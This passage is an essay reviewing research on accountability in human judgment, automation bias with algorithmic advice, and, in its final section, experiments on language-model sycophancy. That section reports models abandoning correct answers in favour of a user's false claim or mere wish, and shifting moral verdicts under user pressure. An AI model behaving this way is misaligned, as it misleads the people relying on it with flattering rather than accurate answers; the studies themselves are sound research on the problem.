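According to Lerner and Tetlock, people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience that meets five conditions. The audience's views are unknown, it wants an accurate judgment, it cares more about how the person reached that judgment than about a particular result, it is reasonably well informed, and it has a legitimate reason to ask.

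The manager's director would qualify by not revealing an opinion of Tom, wanting the best team leader, asking how the manager compared the candidates, knowing what the job involves, and being responsible for the team. A director who knew nothing about the job might accept jargon as an explanation, and one who was merely nosy might get only a two-line email in reply.

The evidence for early notice and for the five conditions on the audience varies a lot:

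| Condition | Direct tests | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The person learns early | Three experiments that measured errors | Early notice reduced errors, and late notice did little or nothing |
| Views are unknown | The 1983 and 1989 attitude experiments | More complex thought, but no measure of error |
| Interested in method | Many | Mixed, with several null results |
| Wants accuracy | Few | Mostly inferred by comparing studies |
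| Well informed | Few | Mostly inferred by comparing studies |
| Has a legitimate reason to ask | Few | Mostly inferred from research on surveillance and control |

The evidence is strongest for telling people early that they will have to justify themselves, because the comparisons were made within the same experiments, between people who differed only in when they were told. The claim that an audience with unknown views reduces errors more than one with known views is only inferred from comparing separate studies, because most of the experiments that measured errors did not include an audience with known views.

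Such inferences are shaky. If accountability helped in a study with an expert audience and failed in one with a lay audience, expertise might explain the difference, but so might the task, the participants or luck. The conditions may also depend on one another. For example, an ignorant audience may do a lot of harm if people know which option it favors, but none if its views are unknown. Testing every combination of six yes-or-no conditions would take 64 groups, or 2,560 people with 40 per group, as in the 1989 experiment.

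Researchers have done little since 1999 to test the conditions separately. Sluga notes that experimenters trying to reduce a bias generally adopted the combination the earlier literature recommended, with early notice and an unknown audience. They used it in studies of loss aversion, negotiation and auditors' tendency to read new information as supporting the option they already favor. Comparing the whole combination with no accountability can show that it works, but not whether the unknown audience contributed to the effect.

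### Which errors more thought can fix

Lerner and Tetlock also proposed that accountability should reduce a bias when it arises because people aren't examining their own thinking, and when closer attention to the information is enough to correct it. The order-of-evidence bias in the murder case and the bias in the assigned-essay study both fit this description.

Accountability should have no effect when people lack the skill a judgment requires. Suppose one candidate in ten would fail as a team leader, and a personality test flags 80% of those who would fail and 20% of those who would do well. The test flags Tom. Out of 100 candidates, it would flag 8 who would fail and 18 who would do well, so Tom's chance of failing is 8 in 26, or about 31%. A manager who has never learned to combine these figures may well think it is 80%, and she could study the report all week without finding her mistake.

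Accountability should make a bias worse in two ways. People may give more attention to information they don't realize is irrelevant, such as Robert's tennis. Or the biased choice may be the easiest to defend, such as the beer that was better than its decoy.

The rule fits the older findings well, but it was designed to fit them. Applying it to a new bias requires knowing in advance whether people will recognize a piece of information as irrelevant, or which option they will find easiest to defend. With self-interest bias, for example, one could argue that people judge a cheat who benefits them kindly because they aren't thinking critically, in which case accountability should help. After Lu and colleagues found no reliable reduction in the bias, one could argue instead that people can't see it in themselves however hard they look. A stricter test would be to have people who don't know the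 results sort a list of biases by the rule, and only then run the experiments.

Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, later rejected two simpler answers about when accountability improves judgment and offered a framework with several psychological and institutional factors. The framework is probably closer to the truth, but it also gives researchers more ways to explain a surprising result afterwards.

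### Adding up 266 experiments

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, collected 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability has many desirable effects on how people decide and behave. Their method limits what we can learn about the size of these effects, because they scored each test as 1 for a positive effect, 0 for no effect and −1 for a negative effect, then averaged the scores. For example, two positive results and one null average 0.67, whatever the size of the effects.

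An average like this measures how often researchers found an effect. Suppose accountability improves some judgment, and each of 20 experiments has a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. About 10 will detect it, giving a score of about 0.5, which makes it look as if accountability works only half the time. If journals publish all 10 successes but only 2 of the 10 failures, the score rises to 0.83. Readers can't tell from either score whether the improvement is large enough to matter. The average also gives an experiment with 40 people the same weight as one with 1,000.

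*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), which draws on the review, reports that the most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. Researchers tested the quality of decisions 26 times, more than the other outcomes in the same chart but still few compared with the 266 experiments. The literature therefore gives better evidence that accountability makes people work harder than that it makes them right. The students who thought so carefully about Robert show that people can work harder without judging more accurately.

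The review is less helpful than it might have been on timing and the audience. Aleksovska and colleagues drew diagrams of how timing, the standard of evaluation and the relationship with the audience affected various outcomes, but to keep the diagrams readable they removed the outcomes on which nobody had found an effect. Readers therefore can't see from the diagrams where these features made no difference.

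The collection is also both too broad and too narrow for the question of unknown audiences. It includes a trial of police body cameras and a field experiment on monitoring corruption in Indonesia, where being watched or audited may matter more than preparing reasons. It leaves out experiments by Kruglanski and Freund on first impressions and stereotypes, by Vieider on payment, and by Pitesa and Thau on risking other people's money. A search for "accountability" and "experiment" can easily miss studies that use other words for the same thing.

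### Publication bias and replication

There seems to be no meta-analysis that pools the size of accountability's effects across this literature, and no formal test for publication bias in the literature as a whole. Some meta-analyses cover narrower questions; *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings* (Harari and Rudolph, 2017), for example, covers one workplace task. Evidence from such a task can't establish how much an unknown audience affects judgment in general.

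The published effects may be too large. Aleksovska and colleagues searched for published articles, books and conference papers, and their list contains only a few dissertations. Students who find no effect often leave their results in a thesis, as Ploger did. Many of the classic experiments were also small, and small studies reach statistical significance mostly when chance exaggerates the effect.

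The few replications are not very reassuring. The only recorded attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's result on failing investments was unsuccessful, and Ploger's study of integrative complexity and Hoffmann and colleagues' study of process accountability found no effect either. These are only three results from a large literature, and the findings were chosen for retesting partly because somebody doubted them, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. Large replication projects in the social sciences have confirmed roughly half of the findings they tested, and there is no obvious reason to expect research on accountability to do much better.

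Accountability often seems to make people put in more effort. The size of its benefits is uncertain, and they are probably smaller than the famous experiments suggest. The more specific claims about audiences seem less well supported than the general claim about accountability.

### Judges, regulators and advertising staff

About 83% of the experiments in Aleksovska and colleagues' review took place in laboratories, and 73% used students. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports that effects were larger among students than among professionals. Students may be more eager to please an experimenter, and professionals may already be working about as carefully as they can.

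The same study adapted Tetlock's murder case for Dutch professionals. In this version, a semipublic organization had gone bankrupt, and participants read nine pieces of evidence that its chief executive had mismanaged it and nine that he hadn't. They couldn't take notes or go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and gave their reasons from memory.

Professionals were much more careful than students. Almost half of the 77 regulatory professionals recalled the case without a single mistake, compared with 8% of the 86 students. But expertise didn't protect them from the order of the evidence. Both groups judged the executive more harshly if they had read the incriminating evidence last, and this effect was, if anything, slightly larger among the professionals. (Tetlock had found that the *first* evidence dominated, perhaps because his participants spent two minutes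 thinking before they answered.)

Accountability had no effect in either group. The announcement was one item among the instructions, and the debriefings suggested that some people had missed or ignored it. The researchers therefore ran a third experiment with 85 judges and other legal professionals. Some expected to explain themselves face to face to the peers and professors in their workshop, and they recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than the rest. If the groups were equal in size, the test statistics imply improvements of about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations.

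Participants probably found this audience's views hard to predict, because criminal lawyers judged the executive more harshly than their colleagues did, while commercial lawyers were more lenient. The study had no comparison audience whose views were known.

Accountability did not lead the lawyers to weigh the evidence on one side against the other more often. Many of them, accountable or not, only listed points. The abstract also reports longer decision times and no recency bias under accountability, but the results section gives test statistics only for recall and mistakes. The successful attempt followed an unsuccessful one and used a stronger announcement and different people, so the result needs repeating. It does fit the broader pattern in which accountable people pay more attention without necessarily reasoning in a more balanced way.

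The advertising simulation in *Do the Right Thing* was closer to an ordinary working day. Agency staff gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, saw research data on them, and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Account managers and researchers who were held accountable gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less.

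Each group seems to have moved toward the decision style its own superiors respect, which is analysis for the first group and empathy and personal judgment for the second. As with the manager and the personnel form, people only needed to know what the boss considers a good reason, not which advertisement the boss liked. Commitment can't easily explain the result, because everyone had recorded a private opinion before seeing the data, and the two groups still moved in opposite directions.

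More encouragingly, accountable staff in the experiment relied more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students had done nearly the reverse, relying more on Robert's irrelevant hobbies, so experience in a field may help people recognize weak evidence. But accountability also made the staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not these were accurate. In a meeting, that could leave two departments disagreeing more strongly, with each more certain of its own view.

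### When the questions stop

Most experiments end after one judgment, but managers make decisions for years, and nobody asks about most of them. The Swaddle's *Accountability alone isn't enough to suppress workplace bias* describes several studies, led by Brittany Solomon, of what happens when accountability rises and falls. People who suppressed a bias under high accountability tended to imagine how things would have gone if they had chosen differently. They came to regret the decision and reversed it once accountability was low.

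When accountability was low at first and then increased, people stuck with the biased decision they had already made. Research on commitment would predict this, since by then they had a decision to defend.

The biased choice prevailed in both orders. Suppose the manager wants to promote her friend Priya but chooses Tom because she has to explain her decision on Friday. If nobody asks her to explain her choice for the next vacancy, she may spend the year wondering how Priya would have done and then promote her to make up for it. Her first decision would have been fairer, but her view of the two candidates wouldn't have changed much. Lerner and Tetlock ask whether accountability changes people's thinking or only what they express, and in this setting much of the change seems to have been in what they expressed.

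A firm could make accountability permanent. Castilla (2015), in *Accounting for the Gap*, examined pay decisions at a large private company before and after it introduced procedures that made those decisions more accountable and transparent. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller performance-based rewards than white American-born men with the same ratings in the same jobs. The gap shrank afterward.

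The company introduced accountability and transparency at the same time, so the study can't show how much accountability contributed. Transparency alone might have let senior managers spot and correct unequal rewards, even if the people proposing them thought as before. The study also had no randomly chosen group of managers who continued under the old system. Managers who know that someone will check their pay decisions for fairness have a fairly good idea of what the checker wants to see. If they conformed, the employees who had been losing out still benefited, but the result isn't evidence for the benefits of an audience whose views are unknown.

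*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) describes accountability as a commonly recommended way to reduce discrimination, but notes that no field experiment had tested whether it does so in workplaces.

### Why a superior's views rarely stay unknown

Participants in a laboratory study never meet their partner, a stranger, again, but the manager keeps working with her director and can learn from each reaction. The director's views could therefore become known to her within a few weeks. If she starts with no idea whether the director prefers strong sellers or good coaches, and any single comment points to the true preference 80% of the time, then after three comments in favor of coaching the odds are 64 to 1 that the director prefers coaches.

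She also has good reason to notice what the director wants, because the director may decide on her own promotion, and people tend to get better at reading those who control their careers. Some of this knowledge is useful, since an employee who never learned what her superiors wanted would be hard to work with. But she can't easily learn what the director wants from a team leader without also learning which candidate will please the director.

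In some jobs, people know from the start what their audience wants. Sluga gives the example of a manager who rates her own staff and has to face them afterwards. They all want high ratings, and managers often give them. Asking employees to assess themselves first may make this worse, because the manager then knows exactly how high a rating she must give to avoid disappointing each one.

Intelligence analysts face a harder version of the problem, since the politicians they serve may already have announced their views. Tetlock and Mellers warn that judging analysts by how satisfied policymakers are could encourage them to support a politician's mistaken view of the world. But analysts who answered only to each other might start writing like academics and ignore questions that policymakers urgently need answered. Tetlock and Mellers compare analysts with the Federal Reserve, which sets interest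 rates with considerable independence, but they don't claim to know how independent analysts should be.

Scoring analysts on accuracy would give them less reason to flatter their superiors, but accuracy is hard to score. If an analyst predicts an attack and the government prevents it because of her warning, the forecast looks wrong. An analyst who exaggerates a threat can also say that underestimating it would have been a far worse mistake. American intelligence agencies have therefore emphasized process. A 2007 directive requires analysts, among other things, to explain how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations where appropriate. These habits are sensible, but an analyst can learn to display them and still reach the conclusion her superiors want.

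Organizations can restore some uncertainty about the audience's views. A leader can speak last, or somebody from another department can ask the questions. Tetlock and Mellers note that analysts, before submitting their work, could answer to colleagues whose views they don't know. Sluga suggests adding an audience that wants the opposite, such as a committee that compares ratings across teams and objects to inflated ones. The manager would then face two known audiences that disagree, though she might still avoid the conflict by rating everybody "good".

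Sluga also infers that limiting the flow of information can help, which seems to conflict with Castilla's transparent pay decisions. The two are compatible if the firm does not disclose which answer superiors would like but is open about the decisions managers make.

Another option is to rely less on the manager's motives. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) distinguishes debiasing, which tries to improve how people think, from choice architecture, which changes the setting in which they choose. Accountability to an audience with unknown views relies mainly on debiasing, because it gives the manager a reason to think again but leaves the files unchanged. Removing the candidates' hobbies from the files and hiding their names during a first comparison are examples of choice architecture. Neither change depends on her not knowing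 the director's views, because knowing that the director likes Tom helps her little if she can't tell which file is his.

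## Experiments on people who must answer for decisions made with automated advice

Suppose the manager's firm buys a program that scores candidates from their files, and it gives Tom 82 and Priya 74. The manager still makes the choice and has to explain it on Friday. Expecting the director's questions might lead her to check whether the scores make sense, but it might also make her welcome a score she can cite to justify her choice.

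Research on accountability for decisions made with automated advice began in aviation, where psychologists suspected that cockpit computers meant to prevent mistakes would cause new ones. They used the term "automation bias" for following an automated aid, or assuming nothing is wrong because it gives no alert, instead of checking other available information.

### An aid that is usually right

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press buttons whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong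 directive on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although a look at the instruments would have shown the mistake.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 ordinary events, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 and students without it to 72, which more than made up for the errors. But somebody who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so students who could check it against perfect instruments gained less than one correct response in 100.

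Excessive faith in the aid doesn't fully explain this, because the students thought it was right about 82% of the time, less than the actual 94%. Students who followed more of its wrong directives tended to say that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map (a correlation of 0.66). That is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that making people feel responsible might help.

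In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka had some participants fly with a partner who shared the monitoring, and added the word "Verify" to every directive that half of the crews received. Neither change reduced errors. Crews told that they must verify directives followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, which was not reliably fewer than the 3.84 among crews told that they could verify them. Explaining the two kinds of error people make with such aids, and how to avoid them, reduced the average to 2.59, but did not reduce errors on the unannounced events.

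### Making people answer for how they used the aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability by having participants justify their strategies and results in simulated flights, according to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. People who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer unannounced events, followed fewer wrong directives and performed better on the task as a whole.

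The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. Someone who expects questions about accuracy has a reason to look at the gauges, but if she expects questions only about her steering, she has a reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid.

Participants in this experiment didn't know what the experimenter would ask, but they could mostly guess the experimenter's views, much as in the personality-prediction experiment. They knew the instruments were always right, so they could please the experimenter by agreeing with the instruments. The result is good evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias when people have something reliable to check the aid against. Like most of the earlier experiments on error, though, this one had no comparison group that answered to an audience with known views.

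The manager has no such gauges. Suppose the program picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time. If she overrules ten of its picks at random, she will on average turn nine right choices into wrong ones and correct one mistake. Overruling helps only if more than half of the picks she overrules are wrong. Accountable students gave too much weight to irrelevant facts about Robert, and an accountable manager could likewise overrule a good recommendation because of irrelevant facts about a candidate.

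### Pilots who felt accountable

The same research group tested accountability with airline pilots in simulated flights. Assigning pilots to be accountable did not significantly change their performance. In a further analysis, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

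This correlation is weaker evidence than the students' results. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so making a careless pilot feel accountable might not improve his flying. Pilots who had just checked everything may also have been readier to say they felt accountable. And the researchers ran this analysis after their planned comparison found no effect. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) similarly reports the benefit for people who "perceived themselves as accountable", which mixes what the experimenters did with how participants felt.

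The null result is hard to interpret too. Pilots already answer to their airline and are responsible for everyone on board, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may add very little accountability. If so, accountability might affect pilots' decisions a lot even though the experiment barely increased it.

When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot who followed a false warning could therefore sincerely report having confirmed it, which matters for any rule that asks people to explain their decisions afterwards.

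Later results are mixed. In an experiment on choosing staff with a computerized dashboard, telling people about possible errors in the system led them to check its output more, but telling them they were responsible for the decision did not. This fits the training result from the flight simulator. Telling people they are responsible is also a weaker condition than leading them to expect questions.

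Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a computer game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures: how many resources people shared with the partner, and the two players' scores. They did not differ reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the study's measure of accountability. People who think nobody is collecting data have little reason to play seriously, so we may not learn much from the comparison about the effect of having to explain decisions.

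Comparing studies in which people had more or less reason to care provides some indirect evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. The survey suggests that much of the bias arises because participants have no incentive to check. But experts are also better at spotting wrong answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of expertise.

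Automation bias also looks less common in some recent work with specialists. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports a rate of about 7% for the bias in its purest form, though this isn't directly comparable with the students' 3.92 wrong directives out of six. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse.

### A recommendation as a ready defense

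Accountability has so far worked, if at all, by giving people a reason to check the advice. But the advice also gives them a way to defend following it. If the manager promotes Tom and he does badly, she can tell the director that the program rated him higher, whereas if she promotes Priya and Priya does badly, she has to explain why she ignored the score.

This removes much of the benefit of an unknown audience. The manager still doesn't know which candidate the director prefers, but she knows that the director can see the scores and that almost any director would accept "I followed the program" as at least a respectable answer. Like Simonson's decoy, the score gives her an easy justification, so she no longer needs to imagine objections from both sides.

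The pressure to follow automated advice is greatest when only one kind of mistake gets noticed. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote the legal scholar Surden's example of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, the judge faces a record showing that she overrode a precise number. They also mention a school therapist who thought he would be unlikely to go against an AI evaluation that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. In both cases, following the warning may be a mistake that nobody discovers.

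People can also use this defense to excuse themselves privately. Cummings argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm their decisions do. A person may then feel less need to look for objections, even if no one else would accept her excuse. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, so that they can't leave the effort to each other. In Skitka's study of crews, however, adding a second person made no reliable difference.

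### Does the defense work?

Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public blames a decision-maker less for following an algorithm. Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge had no advice. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison, so the judge either followed or rejected the advice. The 2,765 respondents in the first study rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

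Compared with a judge who had decided alone, respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm about 0.8 points more and one who had rejected it about 0.5 points more. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Advice from the probation officer had a similar effect to advice from the algorithm. The differences were small and weren't statistically significant in a second study with 1,423 people, so the safest reading is that the advice made little difference to blame.

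The second study also suggested that some respondents thought a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated her duty to use her own judgment. This accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for following it, but judging from the figures, the extra blame totaled only about a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale.

When the judge had rejected the advice, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed her about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. An overseer therefore has more reason to follow the algorithm if she expects to answer to people who trust experts than if she expects to answer to people who don't. If she doesn't know which group she will face, she can't be sure that pointing to the advice will satisfy them, and this kind of doubt is supposed to make people think more carefully.

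The experiment covers only the mistake of releasing a defendant who reoffends, since nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended. Its audience was the general public, and a superior who had paid for the program or a lawyer looking for negligence might judge an override more harshly.

### People lean on algorithms when they expect scrutiny

Overseers' belief that they can deflect blame onto automated advice can change their decisions, even if that defense wouldn't work. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame when they follow the recommendation. The judges may also have simply treated the recommendation as useful information.

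In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 people recruited online to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a business loan application for a lender to review. Everyone made an estimate, saw a second one that was always 6% lower and came from either an algorithm or a realtor, and then gave a final figure.

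The researchers measured reliance as the weight people gave to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Based on the reported average weights, somebody who starts at $400,000 and sees an estimate of $376,000 would finish at about $387,300 with a weight of 0.53, and at about $382,700 with a weight of 0.72. Half of the participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

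| Adviser | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, accuracy not stated | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, 90% accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Realtor, accuracy not stated | about 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Realtor, 90% accurate | about 0.67 | 0.79 |

When people didn't know how accurate the advice was, expecting a lender's review made them rely much more on the algorithm but hardly any more on the realtor. If they had only wanted to avoid reporting an inflated price, they should have also moved toward the realtor's lower estimate.

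Aghazadeh and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference and ran a further experiment to explain it. Among people reporting to a lender, those told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm to the realtor more strongly than those told to aim for accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that people use algorithms as a defense, because it suggests that they choose them partly to look impartial and not only to get the price right.

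The main experiment is weaker evidence about accountability. Selling a house and applying for a loan differ in many ways, and people facing the lender reported only slightly more pressure to justify using the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a 7-point scale). The house had no true value against which to check the answers, so the extra reliance wasn't necessarily a mistake. Under scrutiny, the 90% accuracy figure increased reliance on the realtor but not on the algorithm. The researchers suggest that people who expect review notice that 90% accuracy means 10% errors, and are less forgiving of a machine's errors.

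*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* reports a related result from a preregistered experiment with 538 managers. When reminded that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, they favored AI advice over human advice. They may have wanted to be able to justify their decisions in court. But they may have thought the AI was less prejudiced, and the same study found that combining managers' assessments with the AI's might reduce ethnic bias. Any experiment on this needs to measure whether the advice people follow is correct, because otherwise it can't distinguish people who use advice well from people who follow it to avoid blame.

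### Following advice selectively

A person can also accept advice when it confirms a stereotype and question it when it doesn't. In survey experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a negative stereotype about a group, but no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The researchers did not find this selective pattern in a later sample of civil servants, surveyed shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused more than 25,000 people of childcare benefit fraud. Officials had reportedly justified those decisions by pointing to the algorithm, without knowing why it had flagged anyone. The civil servants in the survey had just seen what the public would object to, so they may have been conforming to an audience whose views they knew.

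In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to repeat the experiment with some participants randomly assigned to pre-decisional accountability. The abstract describes the design but gives no results, and in 2024 they still listed this kind of accountability among the remedies that needed testing.

Accountability may not be enough. An overseer who follows a stereotyped recommendation can point to the score, and her audience may share the prejudice behind it. A single decision also doesn't reveal whether she uses the program's advice selectively. If the manager accepts the program's recommendation of Tom, the director can't tell that she would have questioned a recommendation of Priya. Someone who reviewed all her decisions for the year might notice that she overrules the program only when it favors women.

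### The program's explanation and the manager's

Many AI systems now give reasons along with their recommendations. It would be easy to count these as accountability, but the explanation goes in the other direction. When the manager justifies her choice to the director, *she* expects to be judged, so she has a motive to look for weaknesses in it. When the program gives her a paragraph about why Tom is the better candidate, nobody has asked her anything. (Whether that paragraph reflects what actually produced the score is a further problem.)

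The evidence that such explanations make people more careful is poor. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that explanations alone don't reduce overreliance and can increase it by making people trust the system more. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations in favor of an AI's answer without examining them closely. The paper suggests giving supporting explanations mainly when a person trusts the system too little.

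Combining accountability with automated explanations could make things worse. If the manager has to write a justification and the program has already produced a good one, the easiest way to satisfy the director is to put the program's reasons in her own words. The director would then learn almost nothing about whether she had thought the decision through. An experiment could test this by giving people some wrong recommendations and varying both whether the recommendations come with explanations and whether people must justify their decisions. If the explanations cancel the benefit of accountability, people who receive explanations and must justify their decisions should catch fewer errors than people who only have to justify them.

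Much recent research has focused on other remedies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides them into those that help people understand the AI and those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves. For example, a remedy of the second kind is to have the manager record her own choice before she sees the scores. The 1989 audience experiment suggests that she may then defend that choice against good advice. Aghazadeh's participants had also given a first estimate, however, and they still moved more than halfway toward the advice. But revising a private guess about a house price is presumably easier than reversing an announced promotion.

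*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses "reflection machines", tools that add friction to make operators think critically about a system's advice. A tool that asked the manager why she had discounted Priya's sales record would play part of the director's role, and she couldn't easily guess which answer it would favor. But she may not care how it rates her. In a survey experiment reported in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), citizens considered humans more legitimate recipients of an account than AI systems. If overseers feel the same way, they may answer a machine's questions more briefly and with less thought than a person's.

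The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes accountability among the factors that automation bias depends on, but newer experiments that vary accountability directly are still in progress. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial in which people forecast product demand with help from an AI tool. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others learn that a separate analytics team is. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date in December 2027.

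The researchers plan to have about 80 people per group, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.44 standard deviations, though they might miss a smaller one. In a second experiment, they will separately vary who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI's output, which should help show which part of accountability affects reliance. But none of these is the same as expecting to explain a decision to someone. For example, a person who knows she will be blamed for a decision may not have to justify it to anyone.

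## Tests of language models that must answer to an evaluator

Suppose the firm replaces its scoring program with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies one small piece at a time. The model reads the candidates' files, recommends Tom and explains why in a paragraph. If the director then checks its work, the model has to answer to an evaluator.

The social contingency model, the theory behind the human experiments, may not apply to language models. It assumes that people want approval and dislike effort, and nobody knows whether a language model has anything like these motives. A language model could still behave as if it did. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training could produce conformity even if the model has no wish to please. Researchers can test for this behavior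 without knowing whether the model has these motives.

### Agreeing with a user who can't see the answer

Sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with a user's stated beliefs or preferences, looks a lot like the conformity of students who sounded more liberal when their partner was liberal. A common explanation is that the model is seeking the user's approval. If so, it should agree less when the user will never see its answer.

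*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is C", where C was a plausible wrong option. Some prompts said that the user would see the model's answer and might respond. Others said that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never learn it.

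The user's false claim shifted answers toward the wrong option by a similar amount whoever would see the answer. This result would mean little if the models had ignored the information about who that was, so the researchers asked them who would receive the response and gave them a side task in which the best choice depended on the recipient. For example, one option earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while another earned 0.4 points regardless. The models understood who would receive the response and used that information in the side task.

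The experiments on students' political attitudes had no such comparison, because everyone who learned a partner's views also expected to meet that partner. Learning the opinion alone seems to have been enough for these models.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly a failure of a useful ability, revising an answer in light of new information. In their other experiments, the models also followed false claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools, more often than the user's. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often sided with the source. On this view, models give too much weight to a user's opinion, which is weak evidence.

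The researchers also altered two small models. Each model has billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes, and the researchers set 1,000 that supported sycophancy to zero. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, then gave in to users on 38% of test questions, down from 57%. But it also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Training a model to resist its users could therefore make it worse at learning from good evidence.

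The experiment counts against the idea that a model agrees with a user to please whoever will read that particular answer. But approval could still have contributed to the habit during training. If raters rewarded agreement, a model could have learned to agree whenever a user states an opinion, regardless of who will read the reply.

In the same paper, the second small model, Qwen2.5 7B, abandoned a correct answer 51% of the time when the user expressed a belief or a doubt, but 74% of the time when the user expressed only a wish, as in "I really want the answer to be B." A wish is not evidence about which answer is right, so this result is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Llama abandoned correct answers about equally often in both cases, and the researchers didn't report this comparison for the four larger models.

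In both conditions of the audience test, the instructions said that only factual correctness counted and that the user's approval would never affect the score. The test could therefore miss a model that seeks approval only when approval raises its score. A stronger test would tell the model in the visible condition that the user will rate its answer. The models also replied with a single letter, so they could not flatter the user or soften criticism, as a person might with an audience.

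### Opinions on moral questions

Removing the 1,000 numbers hardly changed how often user pressure reversed the small models' moral verdicts (from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen). So even if models treat a user's factual claims as evidence, they may go along with a user's moral views for another reason.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four older models to judge 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In some versions, they added a sentence in which the narrator claimed innocence, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The share of verdicts that the narrator was solely at fault rose by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a sycophantic model should have become more lenient. In one dispute, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated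 tea. When he sounded sure of himself, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

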